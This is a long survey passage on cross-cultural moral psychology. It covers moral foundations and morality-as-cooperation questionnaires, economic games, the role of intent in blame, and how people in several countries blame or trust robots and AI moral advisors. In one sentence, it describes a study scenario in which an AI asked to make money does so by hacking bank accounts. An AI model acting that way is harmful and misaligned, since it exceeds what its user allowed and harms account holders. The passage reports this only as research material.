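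The evidence for this reply is good for some foundations and poor for others. In the mostly American sample, support for redistributing wealth correlated at 0.56 with equality but at only 0.03 with care, so these two are clearly different. The binding foundations are harder to separate. As Atari and colleagues expected, authority scores predicted right-wing authoritarianism, with a correlation of 0.69, but purity predicted it slightly better, at 0.73, and loyalty correlated with it at 0.61. The binding foundations also overlap in data from 1,282 Norwegians who took the original questionnaire. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 among the three.

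Besides the model with separate loyalties to clan and country, other researchers have proposed adding liberty, honor and honesty as foundations. The theory's founders are open to additions, and have written that there may be 74 foundations, or 122, but certainly more than one. This makes the theory easy to improve and hard to refute, because any new split counts as progress, however many foundations result.

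*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) notes that Suhler and Churchland disputed the claim of innateness in 2011 and called the choice of foundations "contrived". Defenders reply that "innate" means only that a first draft exists before experience, which culture can then revise. Atari and colleagues cite evidence that young children and, to some extent, other primates show concern for both equality and proportionality.

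That is the right kind of evidence, but none of it comes from the questionnaires, which can't show whether a moral concern is innate. Adults in 19 countries could share a concern because they were born with it, because every society has to solve the same problems, or because ideas spread. And if researchers attribute similarities to innate morality and differences to culture, no pattern of national scores could count against the theory.

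### Comparisons the questionnaire now supports

With the MFQ-2, researchers can compare average scores for care, proportionality and authority among online adults in the 19 populations tested. Comparisons of equality and loyalty are also defensible but less secure. With about 205 people per country and a standard deviation of 0.8, a gap of less than about 0.15 between two averages on any foundation could be due to chance. New Zealand and Ireland, at 3.48 and 3.49 on authority, are effectively tied. Researchers should be especially cautious when a country's scores are uniformly high or low, like Egypt's or Japan's, and check whether the pattern holds when they compare foundations within the country.

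Ranking countries on purity is not justified, although a gap as wide as the one between Egypt and Ireland is unlikely to be entirely an artifact. Comparing how purity relates to something else, such as age or religion, is safer because nearly all of purity's loadings matched across countries. Combined scores for individualizing and binding concerns don't work well outside the West. Researchers need to test invariance separately for countries beyond the 19.

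AI researchers already use the questionnaire. For *D3CODE* (2024), people from different cultures filled it in after labeling text as offensive or not, so that researchers could relate their judgments to their values. This is reasonable because the same people supplied both the scores and the judgments. Predicting attitudes toward machines from national averages would be much riskier. None of the 36 statements mentions a machine, so a high authority score in Nigeria might mean that people there would resent a chatbot that contradicts their elders, or that they would defer to a chatbot the government had approved.

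## Cooperation as a candidate for shared morality

Moral foundations theory offers no way to decide how many foundations there should be. A rival theory, morality as cooperation, derives its list of moral rules from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. According to this theory, moral rules are solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation, so each kind of problem should have a matching rule, and people in every society that faces the problem should approve of that rule. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) derived seven rules this way and looked for them in descriptions of 60 societies.

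### From problems to rules

"Cooperation" here covers any situation in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. This includes quarrels, because both sides do better if they can settle them without injury.

Relatives share genes, so natural selection can favor helping them when the benefit to the shared genes outweighs the cost. This gives rise to a duty to help kin. Hunters who would all gain from hunting together still need to know where to meet and whom to follow, and loyalty to the group and its customs solves that problem. When people exchange favors, some take without giving, and the remedy is to help only those who help in return. The resulting rule of reciprocity includes gratitude, repayment, and revenge.

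Conflicts over food, land or mates lead to four more rules. Rivals can display their strength instead of fighting, and the weaker one can yield, so bravery and deference become virtues. They can also divide what they both want (fairness) or leave it with whoever already has it (property).

A small game shows how the property rule could arise. Suppose two herders want the same pasture, which is worth 4 points to either. Each can fight or back down. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the pasture or losing 10 points to injury, so each averages (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. If only one fights, that herder gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both back down, they share the pasture and get 2 each.

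Now suppose all herders follow one rule: fight if you were there first, and back down if you weren't. A herder who arrives first half the time gets 4 when first and 0 when second, an average of 2. Someone who always fights gets 4 when first but −3 when second, an average of 0.5. Someone who always backs down gets 2 when first and 0 when second, an average of 1. So no herder gains by breaking the rule, and nobody gets hurt as long as everyone follows it.

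But the opposite rule, that the newcomer fights and the first arrival backs down, produces the same payoffs. The game explains why herders would benefit from having some rule about who gets the pasture. Explaining why the rule favors possession requires further facts, such as that under the opposite rule, land would change hands every time someone new turned up.

The game also doesn't explain why people would consider the rule moral. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people could like cooperation the way they like ice cream, and that rats and dogs cooperate without any apparent idea of right and wrong. Curry and colleagues reply that cooperation depends on other people, who demand it of us whether we like it or not, and that this is why moral rules seem objective. This is a reasonable guess, but the study doesn't test it.

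### Sixty societies in an archive

The evidence comes from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. Curry and colleagues used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material and an ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and knew the language. The sample is spread out to reduce Galton's problem.

They collected every paragraph that the archive's indexers had labeled "ethics" or "norms", and added others through keyword searches. This produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704. Coders decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. Two of the authors read all the paragraphs, and a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 that seemed relevant.

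The coders' initial agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.75 for property to 0.14 for fairness. The third coder had counted sharing in general as fairness, while the authors counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on every paragraph.

They ended up with 962 moral judgments, and 961 of them were favorable.

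| Rule | Favorable judgments | Societies with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Respect property | 218 | 54 (90%) |
| Help kin | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Support the group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocate | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Defer to superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Be brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Divide fairly | 17 | 9 (15%) |

The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other passages about Chuuk describe respect for property as good, so Curry and colleagues don't count Chuuk as a society that rejects the rule. They suggest that in this case people valued a display of dominance more than respect for property.

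They also found no statistically significant differences between regions in how often the rules appeared. They report this as equal frequency in every region, which is too strong, because a test with only about ten societies per region could easily have missed sizable differences.

### A program reads 256 societies

Reading by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, turned the theory into a dictionary. For each rule, they listed words for keeping it and words for breaking it. The lists for heroism, which replaced bravery and also covered generosity, included "gallant" and "cowardly". A program then calculated what share of the words in each paragraph came from each list, using 9,653 paragraphs on ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. The shares differed only slightly between regions, and between farmers, herders and foragers.

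Alfano and colleagues used the hand-coded paragraphs to work out which word counts indicated that a rule was present, and then estimated how many societies had each rule. In the 196 new societies, the estimates ranged from 43% for fairness to 88% for supporting the group.

These estimates are rough. The program matched the human coders on about 80% of paragraphs, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the rules were rare. Of 2,436 hand-coded paragraphs, 138 were about helping kin, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 94% of the time. The program found 110 of the 138 but also flagged 469 others, so fewer than one in five of its flags were correct. In the original 60 societies, the program found fairness in 58%, while the human coders found it in 15%.

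Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate. They argue that it should be about the same in both sets of societies, because the word counts were similar. They conclude that the true frequencies are similar too. This is plausible, but nobody has hand-coded the new societies to check.

A more basic limitation is that the program can't distinguish praise from blame. It gives the same score to "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad." The larger study therefore shows that ethnographers around the world wrote about these subjects, but the evidence for the claim that people everywhere approve of the seven behaviors still comes from the original 60 societies.

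When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Two ethnographers contradicted each other about whether the Navajo feel obliged to repay a favor. Another ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between the seven rules. That interpretation works for cattle raids, where courage outranks property, but not well for the !Kung, who apparently just don't admire warriors.

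### How much 961 out of 962 can show

The score is partly a result of the coding instructions. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, even though a writer who uses those phrases may not be reporting anyone's moral judgment. The property rule prohibited stealing "from your group at least", so admiration for robbing outsiders would not have counted as evidence against the rule.

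The categories are also broad enough to include opposites. Reciprocity covers both taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologizes, and fairness covers both equal shares and shares in proportion to effort. A society that praises vengeance and one that praises forgiveness would therefore appear to agree. Such agreement is evidence of a shared concern more than of a shared direction, in the terms used for universality.

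On average, coders found evidence for 4.4 of the seven rules per society, and for the Somali and the Khasi of India they found only one. Curry and colleagues attribute the missing rules to gaps in the ethnographies, and they did find more rules in societies with more text (a correlation of 0.43). That is a reasonable answer to the objection that fairness is rare, but missing evidence doesn't show that a society approves of a rule. If nine randomly chosen societies all approve of fair division, as many as 28% of all societies could still disapprove, at the usual 95% confidence level. For property, with 54 societies, the figure is about 5%.

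People could also be indifferent to a rule, but the coders had no category for this. When a reviewer raised the problem, Curry and colleagues replied that they would have noticed any explicit indifference and had seen none. This is weak reassurance, because ethnographers rarely record that people have no opinion about something.

Bloom asks what could refute the theory. Some utilitarians deny that family ties have special moral weight, and anarchists reject deference. Curry and colleagues call such people outliers, because their search was designed to find societies with such views and found none. But they also hold that people condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with greater cooperation. This makes a counterexample hard to find, because almost any act that people condemn interferes with something else they value. The theory would be easier to test if it specified in advance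 which rule should take priority in which circumstances.

The theory could also fail by omitting parts of morality. Bloom mentions sex and the treatment of the dead, and two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, mention the Hindu ban on killing cows. Curry and colleagues reply that much of sexual morality may be cooperation about sex, with infidelity as a breach of contract, for example. Hindus might protect cows as family, as a mark of group identity, out of gratitude or as signs of wealth. Any of these could be right, but listing four possible explanations doesn't yet explain the taboo. Bentahila and colleagues also object that the theory neglects disgust and purity. Honesty isn't among the seven rules either, although it came up in the ethnographies, and Curry and colleagues leave it for later work.

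Smith and Kurzban also argue that people often condemn acts that would benefit more people, such as killing one person to save five. They ask why the larger benefit isn't decisive if morality serves cooperation. The reply is that moral rules are strategies that usually work, and people apply them without calculating the best outcome each time. This reply fits the trolley results better than the objection does, since people accept the same trade of lives less often when it requires pushing someone than when it requires flipping a switch.

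### When two good things conflict

Even if the study is right that people everywhere approve of all seven behaviors, it doesn't show how they rank them. The finding is compatible with all 5,040 possible rankings.

Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how strongly people held the rules or how they resolved conflicts between them. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that a duty of revenge sometimes gave way to keeping the peace. Apart from the Chuuk case, they found 18 passages in which the rules conflicted, and in half of these the conflict was between family and group. They expect people who mostly deal with relatives to put more weight on kinship, and people who trade with strangers to put more on fairness and reciprocity, but the study doesn't test this.

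Rankings of values can differ within one tradition. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, notes that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right over his father. Both thought that family loyalty and justice were good. An AI assistant that discovered the theft in the family's accounts would need to know which takes priority, and a list of seven good things doesn't rank them.

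Modern voters differ in their priorities too. In *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues compared people's moral values with their politics in samples from the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands and in an international online group. Conservatives consistently put more weight on deference.

### Two questionnaires compared

*Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) turned the seven rules into a questionnaire to measure such differences. The questionnaire covers family, reciprocity, heroism and property, which have no foundation of their own in moral foundations theory. It has no scales for care or purity, because the theory of morality as cooperation implies that these aren't separate moral domains. On this view, people condemn harm when it is uncooperative, as in assault, and approve of it when it serves cooperation,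 as in punishment.

In four studies, answers to the Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire supported seven separate factors, while answers to the original moral foundations questionnaire didn't support its five. But *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* reports that the half of the new questionnaire asking for agreement with moral statements fit the data poorly, while the half about what is relevant to a moral decision fit well.

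The comparison has also become less favorable to the cooperation theory since researchers revised the rival questionnaire. In the revised version, the MFQ-2, the care scale worked most consistently across the 19 populations tested, which is awkward for the theory's claim that care is not a distinct domain.

The 2024 Turkish validation of the MFQ-2 allows a direct comparison with the cooperation questionnaire, because its 1,099 participants also answered that questionnaire's relevance items. Those items showed the expected seven factors. Participants then played a Dictator Game and a public goods game, where players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot that is doubled and divided equally. The researchers drew two participants by lottery and carried out their decisions with real money.

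People with higher total scores on the cooperation questionnaire gave more in both games, with correlations of 0.22 for the common pot and 0.15 for the Dictator Game. The total MFQ-2 score correlated with contributions to the pot at only 0.06. Care, the foundation most closely related to giving, correlated at only 0.08 with contributions to the pot and 0.07 with giving in the Dictator Game. The MFQ-2 better predicted everything else the researchers measured, including religiosity and politics. Across all outcomes, it explained an average of 12% of the variation, compared with 5% for the cooperation questionnaire.

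The cooperation questionnaire predicted generosity and cooperation better, at least in Turkey, but not by enough to be very useful. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences in what people contributed. The two questionnaires also used different kinds of items, so the advantage may come partly from asking people what is relevant instead of what they agree with.

### Shared rules and different conduct

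If stated values predict so little about how individuals behave, shared approval of a rule may also predict little about how societies behave. Economic games can test this.

The first round of Ultimatum Games in small-scale societies covered 15 of them. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the people of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga families farm mostly on their own, while Lamalera's whalers hunt in large crews and have detailed rules for dividing the catch. Offers were generally higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation with people outside the family.

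This is roughly what morality as cooperation should lead us to expect, since people facing different problems put different weight on the rules. It also shows that we can infer little about how people will act in a particular case from the fact that everyone approves of fair division. A Machiguenga player might consider fairness important in a dispute between neighbors but not see a gift of money from an anthropologist as a dispute. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players often refused offers of more than half. The researchers' explanation was that accepting a large gift there puts a person in debt to the giver, so reciprocity seems to have discouraged players from accepting a generous share.

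Public goods games show a sharper difference. The economists Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran one with students in 16 cities, from Boston to Riyadh. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or contribute them to a joint project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 but the group gained overall. After each round, players could pay one token to take three from another member.

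In every city, players punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, they also punished people who contributed as much or more, and did so about as heavily. Punishing these generous players was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens. Where it was common, punishment did little or nothing to increase cooperation. Average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to about 6 in Athens. Players punished generous contributors more often in countries with a weak rule of law and greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, although 16 student groups are a small sample for explaining national differences.

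Revenge is a likely motive. Players weren't told who had punished them, but someone who had contributed little could guess that it was one of the generous players and punish them in return. Curry and colleagues' coders would have classed the revenge as reciprocity and the contributions as support for the group. Students in Boston and Athens could therefore endorse the same seven rules and still earn very different amounts.

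## Blame for intentions, accidents and machines

In the public goods games, players knew how much others had contributed but not why. Outside the laboratory, people often consider reasons when they assign blame. Western courts distinguish murder from manslaughter partly by the killer's intent, and psychologists long assumed that people everywhere weigh intentions in this way. The assumption matters for machines because it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to intend harm.

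### A stolen bag and a poisoned well

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested the assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine.

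Participants heard short stories about a man who hit someone, took a bag, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions he acted deliberately, and in others by accident, for instance because he mistook another person's bag for his own. Other versions didn't mention his intention but gave him a motive to do the act or to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and how much his reputation would suffer.

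Across the ten societies, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on the five-point scale were five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. The ratio was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning the well and only 1.5 for breaking the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba or in Yasawa, where people judged accidents about as harshly as deliberate wrongs. The Hadza also gave it little or no weight in some of the stories about serious harm.

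In other stories, the man had an excuse for hitting someone. Wherever the researchers asked, people judged him more leniently if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. If he wrongly believed he was breaking up a fight, people in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa were much more lenient, but Yasawans were not. His sincere belief that hitting weak people was good for them did not make people more lenient anywhere.

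Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society consider reasons in some moral judgments, but that not every society does so in most judgments. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture), the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts the study shows even this much variation. Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every wrong, and Sperber suspects they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. Barrett replied that differences in how people understood the stories might explain some or even all of the variation, and that the study aimed to measure the variation, not explain it. Sperber's suspicion can't fully explain the Yasawans' ratings, though, because they did change them for self-defense.

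### Thinking about thoughts in Fiji

Yasawans traditionally hold that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, and they discourage talk about it. Anthropologists call such norms "opacity of mind". In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues compared 151 Yasawans with 561 North Americans and 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India. Like Yasawans, Indo-Fijians put family and community first, but they don't have these norms, so comparing the two groups helps separate the effects of the norms from those of collectivism in general.

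The stories now included failed attempts, in which someone meant harm but caused none. People who judge these more harshly than accidents give intent more weight than outcome. The table shows how much worse each group rated the other two kinds of act than accidents, on a five-point scale.

| Group | Failed attempt | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 less bad | 0.29 worse |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 worse | 1.36 worse |
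| North Americans | 0.50 worse | 0.66 worse |

Only the Yasawans gave outcome more weight than intent, and the margin was small. They still considered deliberate harm the worst, so intent mattered to them. They may also have doubted that the accidents were accidental. On average, they rated them as neither deliberate nor accidental, while the other groups rated them as clearly more accidental. McNamara and colleagues mention that belief in sorcery leads some Yasawans to see hidden intentions behind illness and death.

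Before each story in a second study, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them. Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment after listing thoughts than after listing actions. The exercise had no clear effect on the Canadians.

This is good evidence that Yasawans can weigh intentions heavily when prompted to think about them. But thinking about thoughts only made them harsher toward people who meant harm, and did not make them significantly more forgiving of accidents. The study had no group that skipped the exercises, so part of the gap may come from the exercise about actions.

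### Kinship and quarrels over motives

In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues propose a reason why some societies put less weight on intent. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, both clans may agree on what happened, but his own clan will call it an accident and the victim's clan will call it murder. If everyone is related to one side or the other, nobody can judge impartially. A rule based only on the death avoids this dispute. In a society of strangers, by contrast, people must choose whom to deal with, and knowing a person's intentions helps them predict how that person will behave.

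Curtin and colleagues rated the ten societies on kinship intensity, using features such as clans, cousin marriage and extended-family households. They then reanalyzed the original judgments. Their results imply roughly this relationship:

extra harshness for deliberate acts = 0.66 − 0.31 × kinship intensity

Both quantities are in standard deviations, and average kinship intensity is 0. The extra harshness is therefore 0.97 where kinship intensity is one standard deviation below average and 0.35 where it is one above. Nearly all of this change comes from accidents, which people in societies with intensive kinship judged more harshly. They judged deliberate wrongs about the same as everyone else.

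The explanation rests on ten societies, and one of them fits it badly. The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea had some of the most intensive kinship of the ten, yet their published gap between deliberate and accidental harm is 0.85, above the average. Curtin and colleagues acknowledge that the data are correlational and the sample is small.

They also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, under which people are held responsible for harm whatever they intended. Only 38 had enough evidence to classify. Strict liability was clearly present in 16, partly present in 10 and absent in 12. Among the Suku of the Congo, a killer owed the victim's side two slaves, whether the death was murder or an accident. Strict liability tended to be more common in societies with intensive kinship, but the link was not statistically significant.

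Clark Barrett, who led the ten-society study, has since argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intent. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that most evidence of strict liability concerns killings, for which a fixed payment can restore peace without a ruling on guilt. In parts of Madagascar, people believe incest brings disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related, but they readily distinguish accident from malice when someone kills a neighbor's chicken.

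Americans too ignore intent in some cases, such as when they judge speeding or hold a truck driver who hits a cyclist more liable because the trip was for business. Some differences between societies may also come from different ideas of reasonable care. Where water is scarce, putting anything in a well may seem reckless, even if the man believed it was harmless.

Barrett and Saxe are probably right that a single score for each society hides too much. They don't deny that people in different places judge the same story differently, but their examples suggest that Americans may treat an accident caused by a company's machine much as the Suku treated a killing, requiring compensation regardless of intent.

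### Wrongs that are far away or officially approved

Blame also depends on where and when a wrong happens. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read stories about serious wrongs, including theft, rape and wife-beating, to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, Storozhnitsa and California. Participants rated each act, then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

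People in all seven societies judged acts less harshly when they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval also softened judgments in four societies, and in the other three the effect was in the same direction but not significant. These factors softened judgments a great deal among Ukrainian villagers, less among Californians, and very little among Yasawans. The Yasawans gave intent the least weight, but they were not more flexible about these other factors.

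The psychologists Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected that most participants never changed their ratings. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that, among those who did, people who became more lenient outnumbered those who became harsher by more than four to one for authority, nine to one for time and eleven to one for distance. The scale also had only two grades of condemnation, which left little room for small shifts.

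Together, the objection and the reply show that the softening was real but limited. The typical participant thought a distant theft was just as bad as a local one. Some participants may also have given the judgment of people in that place or time instead of their own. None of the stories involved a machine, but if the pattern extends to machines, a regulator's approval of an AI system would protect its maker from blame more in some countries than in others.

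### Robots and programs in the trolley dilemma

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarizes the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of blame. In this theory, people consider whether someone caused a harm and meant to. If the harm was unintended, they consider whether that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. People can apply most of these questions to a machine without deciding whether it has a mind.

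Malle's group gave Americans a dilemma in which a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants blamed a human considerably more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot almost equally for either choice. They seemed to expect the robot to save the larger number of people.

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz ran two experiments comparing Japanese and American participants, since all the earlier studies had been American. In both countries, participants blamed a robot that failed to intervene more than a human who failed to intervene. The similarity is useful evidence because Japan and the United States differ in so many other moral judgments. But both are rich countries full of industrial robots, so we can't infer from this what people in Yasawa would think.

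*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 626 undergraduates in China. The students read about what either a railway worker or an AI program did in the Switch or Footbridge dilemma, and rated the choice on several 100-point scales. The table gives average blame, combining cases of action and inaction.

| Experiment | Dilemma | Blame for the worker | Blame for the AI |
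|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| 2 | Footbridge | 45.8 | 45.4 |
| 3 | Switch | 40.9 | 44.4 |
| 3 | Footbridge | 51.6 | 47.9 |

In the first experiment, students blamed the AI about 12 points more than the worker, whether or not it diverted the trolley. In the second, their blame depended on whether someone pushed the man, not on who did. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the push provokes a strong emotional reaction, while Switch allows calmer reasoning, which leaves room for doubts about machines making such decisions. Another possible reason is that students found the Footbridge story hard to take literally, since a program has no arms.

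The third experiment, in which each student judged both dilemmas, only partly confirmed the result. The gap in Switch shrank to about 3.5 points, and its difference from the gap in Footbridge fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). Students rated the AI's choices in Switch as less permissible than the worker's, but the first experiment had found no such difference. Chinese students may well be harsher on AI in Switch, but it's unclear which of their judgments this affects.

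It is also unclear whether they share the American and Japanese expectation that a machine should intervene. They showed no sign of it in the first experiment. In the third, they gave the worker 47.7 points of blame for diverting the trolley and 34.0 for doing nothing, and gave the AI 44.4 for either choice. This closely resembles the American pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

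Evidence about machines covers far fewer societies than evidence about people. In studies of people, two separate samples of Yasawans put unusually little weight on intent, and distance softened judgments in all seven societies where researchers tested it. The similarity between Japanese and American blame for robots comes from comparing only those two countries. The Chinese experiments had no comparison country, so any difference from the Japanese and American results could come from using students or from describing a program instead of a robot.

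### Who else gets the blame

A machine usually has a user, an owner and a maker, and people can blame any of them. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants, in which people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. Although this seems to suggest the opposite, the findings are compatible because the hacking story compares an AI with its user, while the team studies compare humans with different teammates. The AI in the hacking story also chose the harmful method by itself, whereas the team studies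 left it unclear who was at fault.

When it is clear who is at fault, whether the agent is a human or a machine may matter little to how people assign blame. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 participants stories about driving, medicine and the military in which humans and machines acted together. Participants blamed whichever one broke a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Comparisons between countries are therefore informative only if the stories assign fault identically and participants everywhere can blame the same people and machines.

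Cultures may differ more in how they judge the people connected with a machine than in how they judge the machine itself. *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents* (Zemba, Young and Morris, 2006) argues that East Asians are more willing than Americans to blame a leader who had no part in an accident, because the leader represents the organization. The study was not about AI, but the same reasoning could apply to the head of a company whose robot injures someone. It might also help explain why people in China and South Korea blamed the occupants of driverless cars even though the occupants couldn't control the cars.

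### Would outcome-focused societies blame machines more?

If machines can't intend harm, people who care mostly about intentions should be lenient toward them. People who care mostly about outcomes should blame a machine about as much as a human who caused the same accident. The gap between blame for humans and blame for machines would then be smaller in Yasawa than in Los Angeles.

None of the studies described here tests this hypothesis. The studies of intent in small-scale societies did not involve machines, and the Japanese, American and Chinese experiments used dilemmas about deliberate choices, not accidents.

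The limited indirect evidence doesn't favor the hypothesis. Barrett and colleagues cite older research in which Japanese participants gave intentions less weight than Americans did. If the hypothesis were right, we might expect Japanese participants to blame robots more readily, but the two countries' judgments were parallel. People who care about intentions also may not be lenient toward machines. Participants in the bank-hacking study thought the AI was better able than its user to foresee the harm, and gave it more of the blame.

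Strict liability also requires someone who can pay or suffer. A robot has no property to hand over and no clan to answer for it, so a society that judges by outcomes might hold the owner responsible and hardly consider the robot. To test this, researchers would need to describe the same accident to people in many societies, with a person causing it in one version and a machine in another, and ask separately who is to blame and who should pay.

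## Moral advice from machines and cooperation with them

People blame a machine after it has done harm, but they also have to decide beforehand how to treat it. They may have to choose whether to take a chatbot's advice about lending money to a brother, or to let a driverless car merge in front of them. Researchers study the first kind of choice by showing people moral advice from a machine, and the second by having them play economic games with one.

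### Aversion to machines in moral roles

Most of the evidence that people dislike machines making moral decisions comes from Western samples. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) cites 2018 work by Bigman and Gray that found this aversion. It seems to arise because people think machines have no inner experience. It is part of a wider pattern called algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on machines even when they perform as well as humans or better. For example, people lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. This reluctance is worse for moral questions, because people often disagree about the right answer and so can't agree on how well the machine has done.

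The strength of the aversion depends on the machine's task. In the fifth study of *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants were asked about using an AI either to make moral decisions or to check compliance with moral rules. Their preference for the AI averaged 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants asked about checking were more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives.

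People may remain averse to taking moral advice from a machine even when they agree with it. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often refused to credit a robot advisor even when its advice matched their own thinking. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

### The penalty for utilitarian advice

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that recommends what a person ought to do. Myers and Everett ran four studies of such advisors with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read advice from either human or AI advisors, some of whom recommended sacrificing one person to save others while others opposed it. Some dilemmas resembled Footbridge and others resembled Switch, where people accept the sacrifice more readily. Using both kinds helped the researchers separate distrust of utilitarian advisors from disagreement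 with them.

Participants trusted human advisors more than AI advisors that gave the same advice. They trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian, much as people distrust human leaders who endorse sacrifice. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, trust was also lower when the advice put the welfare of many strangers ahead of people closer to home. Pandemic leaders, by contrast, gained trust by endorsing impartial help. People may want leaders to be impartial but want advisors to understand why their own family comes first.

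Participants also expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human. So a company can't remove the distrust just by building an advisor whose answers people like.

The utilitarian penalty doesn't appear in every study. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), advisors who recommended action scored 4.41 for moral trust on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.80 for those who recommended inaction. On a separate measure of trust in the advisor's abilities, robots that recommended action scored higher than humans who did so. Myers and Everett mention an experiment with a Switch-style dilemma in which people trusted drivers, human or automated, more when they made the utilitarian choice. In a case like Switch, where most people approve of the sacrifice,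 an advisor may gain more trust by agreeing with them than it loses by seeming cold.

### Advice in twelve countries

The largest cross-cultural test is *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), by Scott Claessens and colleagues, with 6,896 participants in 12 countries. It compared human and AI advisors who gave utilitarian or deontological advice, and measured how much people trusted the advisors and whether they changed their own moral judgments. People generally trusted the humans more, and the gap was larger when the advice was utilitarian. They still moved their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) add in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that AI and human advice changed judgments by similar amounts.

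The British pattern therefore holds in a much broader sample, but an average over 12 countries can't show that people in every country prefer human advisors. The same average could come from a moderate preference everywhere, or from a strong one in ten countries and none in two. Everett and colleagues also warn that differences between countries in such research may reflect sampling, response habits or a lack of measurement invariance. Comparing trust in human and AI advice is safer than ranking countries by trust, because response habits probably affect ratings of both kinds of advisor and mostly cancel out.

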